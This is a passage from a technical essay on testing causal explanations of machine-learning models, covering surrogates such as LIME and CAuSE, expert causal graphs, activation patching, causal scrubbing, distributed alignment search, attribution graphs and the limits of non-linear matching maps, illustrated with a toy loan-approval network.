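The three applicants whom the learner approves score 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75. None of the others scores above 0.5, although 110 lands exactly on it. Approving every score above 0.5 therefore reproduces all eight outputs. But the debt coefficient is wrong for every applicant:

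| Income and postcode | Learner's change in output when debt goes from low to high | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| low, other | 0 | −0.25 |
| low, A | 0 | −0.25 |
| high, other | −1 | −0.25 |
| high, A | 0 | −0.25 |

The coefficient is the correct average of the four effects, and the mistake is to read it as the effect in a single case. An examiner can always get the right answer for a single case by calculating the surrogate's decision before and after the change, because this surrogate agrees with the learner on every possible form.

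Real surrogates have no such guarantee, because nobody can fit them to every possible input. In the hypothetical town, the surrogates "income decides" and "postcode decides" both have an output fidelity of 100%. But when someone changes the postcode on the approved forms, each surrogate matches the learner on only one of the two kinds of form. Its interventional fidelity, the rate of agreement after a change, is therefore 50% on those forms.

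Two recent papers report similar gaps in larger systems. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogates missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network more accurate. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models used as stand-ins for closed ones. It finds that two models can match in their predictions or internal mechanisms and still give different credit to the same inputs, and it recommends checking a surrogate at the level at which people will use it.

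Surrogates that copy outputs can still match them very closely. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. Astra could submit inputs and receive predictions but could not see the models' weights. On later patients, its surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, measured as log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a surrogate that an analyst fitted. Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. That is too many for a person to keep in mind, but a surrogate used as an answer key for checking explanations can be that long because a program does the calculating.

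Liu and Yang also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor that worked backwards. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. But 60% of Astra's 1,089 checkable reports of problems failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real steps in the model's predictions that were too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all. Even when a surrogate is accurate, an evaluator still has to test each claim taken from it on the learner.

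### Local fits: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around one input instead of imitating the whole learner. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs the learner on each. It then fits a weighted sum with a limited number of features, choosing the weights to minimise

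Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts of the original remain, f is the learner and g is the surrogate. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to copies farther from the original, where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

The choice of σ can change the explanation. Suppose an evaluator fits a weighted sum to the loan rule around applicant 111, using all eight forms but dividing a form's weight by nine for each field that differs from the applicant's. The coefficients are 0.91 for income, −0.09 for debt and 0.81 for postcode. These are much closer to the truth for this applicant, who would lose the loan without postcode A and would keep it with low debt. Around applicant 101, however, the same procedure gives only −0.09 for debt and 0.09 for postcode, because a weighted sum has no term for two features that matter only when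 both change.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a learner uses by training simple product-review classifiers that used at most ten features per review. LIME's explanations listed ten features each and recovered, on average, more than 90% of the features used. This measure does not penalise an explanation for including irrelevant features or for giving the right ones the wrong weights.

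They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Because they had built in this fault, they could mark people's answers about the classifier as right or wrong. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

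Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that recording only which image patches are present or absent cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", and that a learner may be too irregular for a weighted sum to approximate, even close to one input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in training LIME explanations. An evaluator should at least repeat the fit with new samples and other values of σ, and discard any answer that changes.

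### Generative causal explanations

LIME requires someone to decide in advance what the parts of an input are. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use a generative model to find them. They keep the real classifier and build a model of its inputs, in which independent hidden factors produce an image and the classifier turns the image into an output. Training pushes one group of factors, α, to have a large effect on the output. The other group, β, accounts for whatever else varies between images. The generator g maximises

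C(α, Y) + λ × D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

C is the mutual information between α and the output Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. D measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, and λ sets its importance. Mutual information normally measures association, and it equals a measure of causal influence here only because the factors are independent and nothing else in the model affects both them and the output.

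To choose the number of factors, the team first adds β factors until the generated images stop improving. It then converts them to α factors one at a time, raising λ as needed to keep the images realistic, until the total influence on the output stops growing.

For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure selected one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's output, while changing the β factors altered features such as slant and thickness. For pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure selected two α and four β factors. Randomising an α factor greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomising a β factor hardly affected it. The team also reports that α had much more influence on the output than β, but the accuracy test is better evidence because the training maximised α's influence.

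The main difficulty for grading is that the factors have no names, so somebody has to look at the generated images and decide what each one controls. The learned factors can also combine things that the evaluator wants to separate. For a classifier that requires two conditions to hold, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that a low λ makes both α factors point in nearly the same direction, while a higher λ separates them. In the hypothetical town, a generator that produced only realistic applicants would not need to learn income and postcode as separate factors, so the evaluator could not rely on it to show what happens when only the postcode changes.

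### Causal proxy models

Surrogates can also learn from the learner's responses to changes. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this with the CEBaB restaurant reviews and their human-written variants. They start from a copy of the learner and train it to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

- L_mimic = CE(N(x), P(x))
- L_change = CE(N(x̃), P(x; t))

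N is the learner, P is the proxy, x is a review, and x̃ is the same review with one concept changed. The marker t specifies the change, such as "service becomes negative", and CE increases as two sets of output probabilities become more different. The proxy is trained to predict the learner's response to x̃ using only x and t, so an evaluator can then use it to predict how the learner would respond to a change without rewriting the review. A second version of the proxy replaces the marker with an interchange intervention inside its network.

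The natural comparison is S-Learner, which reproduces the classifier's outputs from a review's concept labels. The table shows errors in the estimated effects for a BERT classifier, using the marker version of the proxy.

| Surrogate and training data | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner, original reviews | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-Learner, with matched real reviews added | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
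| S-Learner, with human rewrites added | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, matched real reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, human rewrites | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Adding rewritten reviews hardly helped S-Learner, so Wu and colleagues attribute the proxy's advantage to its training task rather than the extra data. Part of the gap may instead arise because S-Learner reduces each review to four concept labels, whereas the proxy is a full network that starts with the learner's own weights. Because it starts with those weights, the method as tested can't be used on a vendor's model that the evaluator can only query.

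Even the lowest error, 0.45, is large enough to matter in a test about individual reviews. For one of the other networks, an LSTM, the interchange version of the proxy had a higher error (0.54) than running the learner on GPT-3's rewrite of each review (0.49).

Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the learner, because it rates reviews about as accurately and predicts its own responses better than it predicts the learner's. With human rewrites, the interchange version's error was 0.45 when predicting the learner's responses and 0.38 when predicting its own. If the bank followed this advice, applicants would need to understand the proxy instead of the learner. Until then, the proxy's responses to changes are only estimates of the learner's.

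### CAuSE

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, train a surrogate that writes explanations in words. It explains classifiers that take a picture and text together, such as a detector of offensive memes. A small language model receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". A second classifier receives a numerical summary of the language model's output and tries to reproduce the original decision. Training penalises four things:

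- departures from reference explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o drafted for the memes;
- differences between the two classifiers' outputs;
- differences between their outputs after the same interchange intervention on a random 20% of their neurons;
- differences between their weights.

The team alters the internal representation until the original classifier chooses another class, then checks whether the surrogate switches to the same class. A composite score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the surrogate gives a usable answer. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the classifiers on the meme data.

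| Training | VisualBERT, ordinary inputs | VisualBERT, after changes | CLIP+MFB, ordinary inputs | CLIP+MFB, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference explanations only | 99.5 | 38.9 | 99.0 | 18.2 |
| With output copying | 100.0 | 40.7 | 98.8 | 10.5 |
| Full CAuSE | 99.4 | 51.5 | 99.3 | 52.7 |

A surrogate that matched VisualBERT on every ordinary input scored only 40.7 after changes. Full CAuSE had the best composite score on 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

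Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a proof that their surrogate has the same causal structure as the classifier. The proof assumes that the second classifier becomes identical to the first and that the language components pass the internal representation through unchanged. The scores show that training does not achieve this. Even if it did, the two classifiers would agree because the second was a copy of the first, regardless of the reasons given in the sentence.

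The composite score has a related weakness, because the published algorithm takes the surrogate's answer from the second classifier, but users see only the sentence. For example, when a classifier answered "yes" to whether a picture showed a storm, CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". The team takes this as a sign that the classifier uses a shortcut. That may be right, but testing it would require showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

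### An expert's graph and the intervals it leaves

The methods described so far learn their causal content from data. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* gets part of it from experts, who supply a causal graph of concepts such as age, grey hair and glasses. A generator turns a set of concept values into an image, and the real classifier labels the image. The framework's main quantity is the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability, given an actual image and its label, that setting a concept to another value would change the label.

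The demonstration used photographs of celebrities and a classifier that labels people young or old. In one case, the team asked whether the classifier would label a particular young woman old if she were old. It still labelled her young when the generator aged only her face, but labelled her old when the generator also added grey hair, glasses or both. So the answer depends on how likely she would be to have grey hair or glasses at that age, which cannot be learned from the classifier.

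A graph and data often aren't enough to determine that likelihood either. Suppose 30% of old people and 2% of young people have grey hair. If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, then 28 of the other 98 young people in every 100 would turn grey with age, or 28.6%. If nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old, the figure is 30 out of 98, or 30.6%. Both possibilities fit the data, so the likelihood for a young person without grey hair is only known to lie between 28.6% and 30.6%. For a young person who already has grey hair, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

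The framework calculates such intervals from every set of equations consistent with the graph and the data, and compares them with the answer from the one set the modeller chose.

| Question | Chosen equations | All consistent equations | Concepts treated as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier call this young woman old if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Would it call young people old if they were old? | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
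| Would it call young women attractive if they wore makeup? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The second row covers young people whom the classifier labels young, and the third covers young women without makeup whom another classifier labels unattractive. An examiner could mark as correct any answer inside the interval, and drop questions whose intervals are too wide to separate good answers from bad ones.

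### Who vouches for the graph

The intervals allow for uncertainty about the equations but take the graph as given. In the demonstration, software detected which concepts were related, and a large language model or the model's designer played the expert and chose the direction of the arrows. The resulting graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which the team concedes may not be causal, since the association could come from how the photographs were selected. The team kept that arrow but modelled age and gender as independent, although they are related in the data. Both decisions may be reasonable, but they rest on the modellers' judgement, and neither widens the intervals.

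The generator also introduces error that the intervals don't account for. The team checked by eye that it changed only the requested concepts. But it tends to redraw everyone as typically young or old, so a person near the boundary may get a new label because of a slight, unrequested change in age.

A credible expert would need to know the subject and would preferably draw the graph before seeing the explanations it will support. An evaluator could have two experts work separately and keep only the questions on which their graphs give the same answer. Agreement between two language models would be weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

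Many questions about a learner don't need the graph. For example, an examiner needs only the generator and the classifier to find out what the classifier would do if the same face had grey hair and every other concept stayed fixed. The framework's team prefers total effects because a direct effect depends on which concepts are on the list. Ageing, for instance, has a smaller direct effect once grey hair and wrinkles are listed separately. An examiner can deal with this by stating in the question which concepts stay fixed.

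### Grading an explanation with its own surrogate

Suppose the bank fits the weighted sum to the loan rule, tells every applicant that high debt lowers the score by 0.25, and then uses the same weighted sum to mark a test. The test asks applicant 101 how much high debt would have affected the decision. "By a quarter" would be marked correct, although high debt would have made no difference. An applicant who had tried applying both with and without high debt and answered "not at all" would be marked wrong. The test measures whether applicants remember the explanation, and it would give the same results if the explanation were false. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much this inflates users' scores.

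The research above contains less obvious forms of the problem. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues held a tournament in which a language model ranked explanations partly by how well they matched LIME's account of the classifier. CAuSE won on all three datasets, scoring 1.08 on the memes against 0.98 and 0.93 for its two partial versions. But LIME is itself a surrogate, so the result shows agreement between two surrogates. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their audit script's reports were almost certain to pass the check on them, because the script and the check used the same measures.

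Wu and colleagues' main test avoids this circularity. They trained their proxies on one set of reviews and took the correct answers from the learner's own outputs on human rewrites of other reviews. The rewrites in both sets came from the same kind of crowdwork, so a habit such as making the whole review more cheerful when only the food should improve would affect both training and testing. An evaluator using this design should have different people, with different instructions, write the test rewrites.

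## Matching a causal model to a network's internal computation

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs while computing them differently. This matters for questions about the network itself, such as whether it combines debt and postcode into a single intermediate result before it uses income. An evaluator who has the weights can test such a claim by changing numbers inside the network while it runs.

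### The same change in two models

The loan rule has two steps, W = max(1 − D, P) and Y = I × W, where W is the merged variable called S earlier (1 if debt is low or the postcode is A). Suppose the bank's network is small enough to write out in full:

- a = max(0, D − P)
- b = I
- output = max(0, b − a), where anything above 0.5 means approval

This network gives the right decision for all eight applicants. Neuron a is 1 only for applicants with high debt outside postcode A, so it always equals 1 − W. The evaluator hypothesizes that a corresponds to W.

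An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis with two inputs, called the base and the source. The evaluator runs both inputs through the causal model and the network, copies the value of W from the source run into the base run of the causal model, does the same with a in the network, and lets both base runs finish.

| Run | W | Causal model's decision | a | b | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
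| Base 110 | 0 | refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| Source 000 | 1 | refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| Base 110 with W or a from the source | 1 | approve | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |

The network passes the test with this pair. It is a strict test because the network refuses both the base and the source. If neuron a had carried the source's decision instead of W, copying it would have left the base refused.

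A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree in this way under every intervention in a chosen set. This is the consistency condition for coarse models again, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the causal model and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" means letting the computation finish, τ translates the network's state into values of the causal model's variables, and ω translates the intervention. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement does not determine where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets. Some neurons may not be assigned to any variable.

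Researchers usually can't try every pair, so they report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the network's output after the copy equals the causal model's. A high score can be weak evidence that the causal model matches the network. Eight applicants make 64 ordered pairs, and copying W changes the causal model's decision in only 12 of them. Matching W to a neuron that influences nothing would therefore still score 52 out of 64, or 81%. Researchers should report accuracy on the other 12 pairs separately, because this match would score zero on them.

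### Patching, mediation and scrubbing

An evaluator who doesn't yet have a full causal model can also copy activations to find out which parts of the network matter. This is called activation patching, a term Geiger and colleagues treat as another name for the interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on one input and record its activations.
2. Run it on an altered input that gives a different output.
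3. Copy one recorded activation into the altered run.
4. Measure how much of the original output comes back.
5. Repeat for the other parts of the network.

The loan network approves applicant 100 and refuses 110, who differs only in having high debt. Copying a from the run on 100 into the run on 110 restores the approval, and copying b changes nothing, so debt's whole effect on this applicant passes through a. In causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause acts, debt has an indirect effect through a and no direct effect by any other route.

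In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to study how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, which are units that move information between words. When they replaced the contribution of every other head with an average, 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names remained. But when they disabled the heads that supply the name, other heads took over, as in the experiments reported in *The Hydra Effect*. Removing a part can therefore have little effect even if the network normally relies on it.

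As in the earlier example about refusals, such a result covers only the change and the prompts researchers tried. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that proved brittle when the inputs changed. An examiner can use patching to determine whether a part affected the output on a given prompt, but not to learn the rule by which that part responds to other prompts.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*, tests a complete hypothesis about what each part does.

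1. State which variable each part of the network carries, and which parts don't matter.
2. For each part that matters, swap in its activation from a random input that has the same value of that variable.
3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, swap in its activation from any random input.
4. Compare the network's performance before and after the swaps.

If the hypothesis is right, none of the swaps should change the network's output. In the loan network, the swaps allowed by the hypothesis "a carries W and b carries income" never change the decision. The hypothesis "b carries income and a doesn't matter" allows the evaluator to take a from any of the eight applicants. Low-income applicants are still refused, but a quarter of the swaps for high-income applicants produce refusals, whatever the original decision was. Overall, the scrubbed network agrees with the original 81% of the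 time.

The random swaps improve on ordinary patching because they lower a hypothesis's score when it leaves something out. They don't lower the score for vagueness, so a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one part carrying the decision also scores 100%, even though an examiner could learn nothing from it about debt or postcodes.

### Searching for variables spread across neurons

Networks that learn from data rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose the bank's network mixes a and b before it produces an output:

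- u = 0.6a + 0.8b
- v = −0.8a + 0.6b
- output = max(0, 0.2u + 1.4v)

Every decision is the same as before, but copying either neuron from source 000 into base 110 now fails.

| Change to base 110 | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 (refuse) |
| Copy u | 0 | −0.2 | 0 (refuse) |
| Copy v | 1.4 | 0 | 0.28 (refuse) |
| Copy the combination 0.6u − 0.8v | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 (approve) |

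The last row works because 0.6u − 0.8v equals a. The evaluator has rotated the axes so that one lines up with W. Distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for such a rotation automatically.

1. Write down a causal model, choose a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
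2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the causal model to compute the correct output after each interchange.
3. Rotate the layer's activations for both inputs, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation, leaving the network alone, until its outputs match the causal model's as often as possible.
5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

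One standard test is the hierarchical equality task, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, rather than in only one. A natural causal model compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that in a trained network, no assignment of whole neurons to the model's variables worked, but a rotation of one layer was enough.

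The search can also fail. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a natural causal model of addition has a variable for carrying the one. Researchers used rotations to look for that variable in the network but could not find a match. The network may add in some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

### Attribution graphs

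Distributed alignment search needs a causal model to start from, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead build a graph from the network's activity on a single prompt.

1. Train a replacement for some of the network's layers, made of a very large number of features of which only a few are active at a time.
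2. Run the original network on the prompt, and keep its attention patterns, which determine which words it takes information from.
3. Add a correction to each replaced layer, so that the replacement gives exactly the same activations as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak links.
5. Label the features that remain by looking at other texts that activate them.
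6. Change some of the features in the original network, and check that its output responds as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is an interchange intervention on a variable that could be called "state", and the answer matched the causal model's prediction.

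Without the corrections, the replacement is much less accurate. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word-piece as the original in about half of cases. The Haiku study reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they couldn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues began to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

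The labels need separate checking because, as Joshi and colleagues warn, automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the underlying structure is random. Each graph covers one prompt, so an evaluator who wants a reference model has to combine many graphs and test the result on prompts that weren't used to make them.

### Why a perfect match can be empty

The rotation in distributed alignment search is one kind of matching map, a reversible translation between a network's activations and the values that the evaluator swaps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network matches any causal model of its task. They make five assumptions:

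- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network does the task correctly.

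These conditions are mild. The team proves that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely meet the second condition before training. The third can fail in theory, but large language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

The proof works because the activations at each layer identify the input, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It takes the activations for applicant 110, finds the value that the causal model gives W for that applicant, and puts it in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates identify the applicant. When the evaluator swaps in a different value of W, the coordinates hold a combination that no real applicant produces, so the map can send it to any activations that yield the required decision. All the computation involving debt and postcodes then happens in the map, while the network provides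 distinct activations for each applicant and a way to produce either decision.

That result proves that such a map exists, but it may still be impossible to learn. The team therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, rotations did noticeably worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which had looked like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. This difference disappeared with the more complex maps, which were close to perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

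They then studied how language models predict the name after "gave a drink to". Their causal model has a single inner variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The language models were from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights.

| Pythia model | Does it learn the task? | Match with a complex map, before training | Match with a complex map, after training |
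|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M | No | Perfect | Reduced |
| 160M and 410M | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |

An untrained language model with random weights can't complete the sentence, yet it scored 100% as an implementation of the causal model. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the causal model almost perfectly at every step. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once training had finished, and their accuracy roughly followed how well the model did the task.

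One causal model of the hierarchical equality task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer from it, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. The team suspected that their maps were too small. When they cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a short list but not a long one. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That is true for this causal model, but the same kind of map succeeded with the others.

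An evaluator who reports 100% interchange-intervention accuracy has therefore shown very little until the report also states what kind of map was allowed.

### Several causal models for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several causal models can fit the same network, and that one causal model can fit several parts of that network.

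Geiger and colleagues give an example of two competing models, both circuits for hierarchical equality. One circuit compares the first pair of objects, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. The other compares the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and passes that answer on. The second circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine whether it does, so a reversible map turns one circuit into the other. However, a simple change in the first circuit, such as fixing the result for the first pair, corresponds to replacing two rules at once in the second.

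Both circuits lead to the same answer key for questions about what the network would answer if given different objects, but to conflicting keys for whether it compares the second pair separately.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store each variable along straight directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that clearly broke this pattern. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies that they think do break it, including one in which a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. Geiger and colleagues count the same finding as linear but multi-dimensional, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane.

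Even if the hypothesis is true, simple maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose the loan network has a third neuron, c, which is 1 for forms that arrive on a Monday and which nothing later in the network uses. An evaluator chooses a map with the coordinates z = c and q = a − c, so the map computes a = q + z to return to the neurons. Applicant 100 applies on a Tuesday, so a, c, z and q are all 0 and the network approves. When the evaluator copies z = 1 from a Monday form, the map returns a = 0 + 1 = 1, and the output becomes max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, a refusal. The map caused this refusal by adding the day of the week to a, which doesn't depend on the day in the network, so the result wrongly suggests that Mondays cause refusals.

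In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the term "parasite feature" for a variable that connects a direction that separates the inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can always connect the two if the property separates the activations cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

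Their first experiment used a rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they found a map under which copying the subject's gender changed the number of the verb in Pythia-1B. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions.

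The Monday rule and the gender rule are easy to reject because the networks' ordinary outputs contradict them. The carry in addition is harder to reject because a causal model that carries the one gives correct sums. A successful interchange would copy the carry of zero from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, so that Llama 3.1 8B answers 81 instead of 91. Rotations had failed at this, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then examined the map and found one direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a second, perpendicular direction that raised or lowered the answer by ten. They could also link the carry direction to changing the answer by other amounts, which has nothing to do with carrying.

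As a further check, they deleted the two dimensions from the network altogether.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Delete the two dimensions that the map found | 98.8% |
| Delete two random dimensions (average of ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the model needed these dimensions to carry the one, deleting them should have made about half of its sums wrong. Deleting them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than random deletions did. Other parts of the network may have compensated, but this is strong evidence that the model normally adds without relying on these dimensions.

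Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of the problem. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described "interpretability illusions", in which a map combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a direction that is normally dormant. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that such a combination doesn't prove a match is false, because a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The reply seems right that geometry alone isn't proof, but the evidence in the addition case is broader, because the same method produced rules that nobody believes and deleting the supposed variable did almost no harm.

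An evaluator can repeat both checks. The first is to run the search on a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. If that rule also passes, the map is too flexible for a pass to count as evidence. The second is to delete the matched dimensions and see whether the network's behaviour gets worse.

### Testing on new kinds of input

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that, for one fixed behaviour of one network, a map that gives complete control is as much as anyone could demand, however complicated it is. They are willing to call this "implementation", even if every network then implements every suitable causal model. They judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training.

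Their example is a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, a language model that really has a variable for whether a price is between two numbers should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that linear matches helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

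This reply matters most for grading, because a reference model is most useful on cases that nobody has run. It has some experimental support. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on a different set, the accuracy was low. Their 100% scores also came from held-out examples, but those examples resembled the training ones, so holding out a random tenth of the pairs is not enough. The bank's evaluator should fit the map on applicants from one town and test it on applicants from another, where high incomes and postcode A don't always occur together.

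Passing a test on new inputs doesn't completely rule out that a map is a lookup table, since the team can't fully explain why its maps generalised as far as they did. They recommend rotations when there is independent reason to expect the network to store information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Earlier researchers had the same problem when they trained small classifiers to read information out of activations, and they never resolved it.

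### Accepting a family of models

Another response is to keep only the questions that have the same answer under every causal model that passes the same tests, as an examiner can do with graphs from two experts. The examiner then doesn't need a single correct causal model. For hierarchical equality, the examiner would keep questions about new objects and drop the question about a separate comparison of the second pair.

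In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to state what it is.

1. Make a variant of each network by altering only parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.
2. Measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
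3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than the other network is.
4. Repeat with new variants. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if each network wins half of these comparisons, as it would by chance, and 0 if it always wins.

The first test used 600 small transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Each was built to follow one of six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the procedures were.

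On the name task, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva can't fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

If the bank replaced its network with a larger one, a test like this could show whether questions about the old network's inner workings were still worth asking. The test has two limits. Sun and Toneva could make variants for the name task only because other researchers had already worked out which parts of each network mattered. The comparison of activations is also linear, so two networks that follow the same procedure could look unrelated if they store their variables in differently curved shapes.

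## Modelling how training data shape the learner

Patching and alignment searches change a network after training, so they can't show whether different training data would have made it behave differently. Some explanations, however, attribute a decision to particular training data. Suppose the bank tells applicant 110, "The learner refused you because it learned from these twelve borrowers", and lists twelve customers with high incomes and high debt who defaulted. Their similarity to the applicant is weak evidence that they influenced the decision, though it may make the list convincing. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, point out that how alike two images look does not fully capture the influence of one on the other.

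To find out whether the twelve training examples mattered, the bank has to retrain the learner without them and resubmit the form. The causal model now represents the training process, so its input is a training set and its output is the resulting learner's output on one case.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, built such a model by fitting a surrogate to the whole process of training a network and running it on one case:

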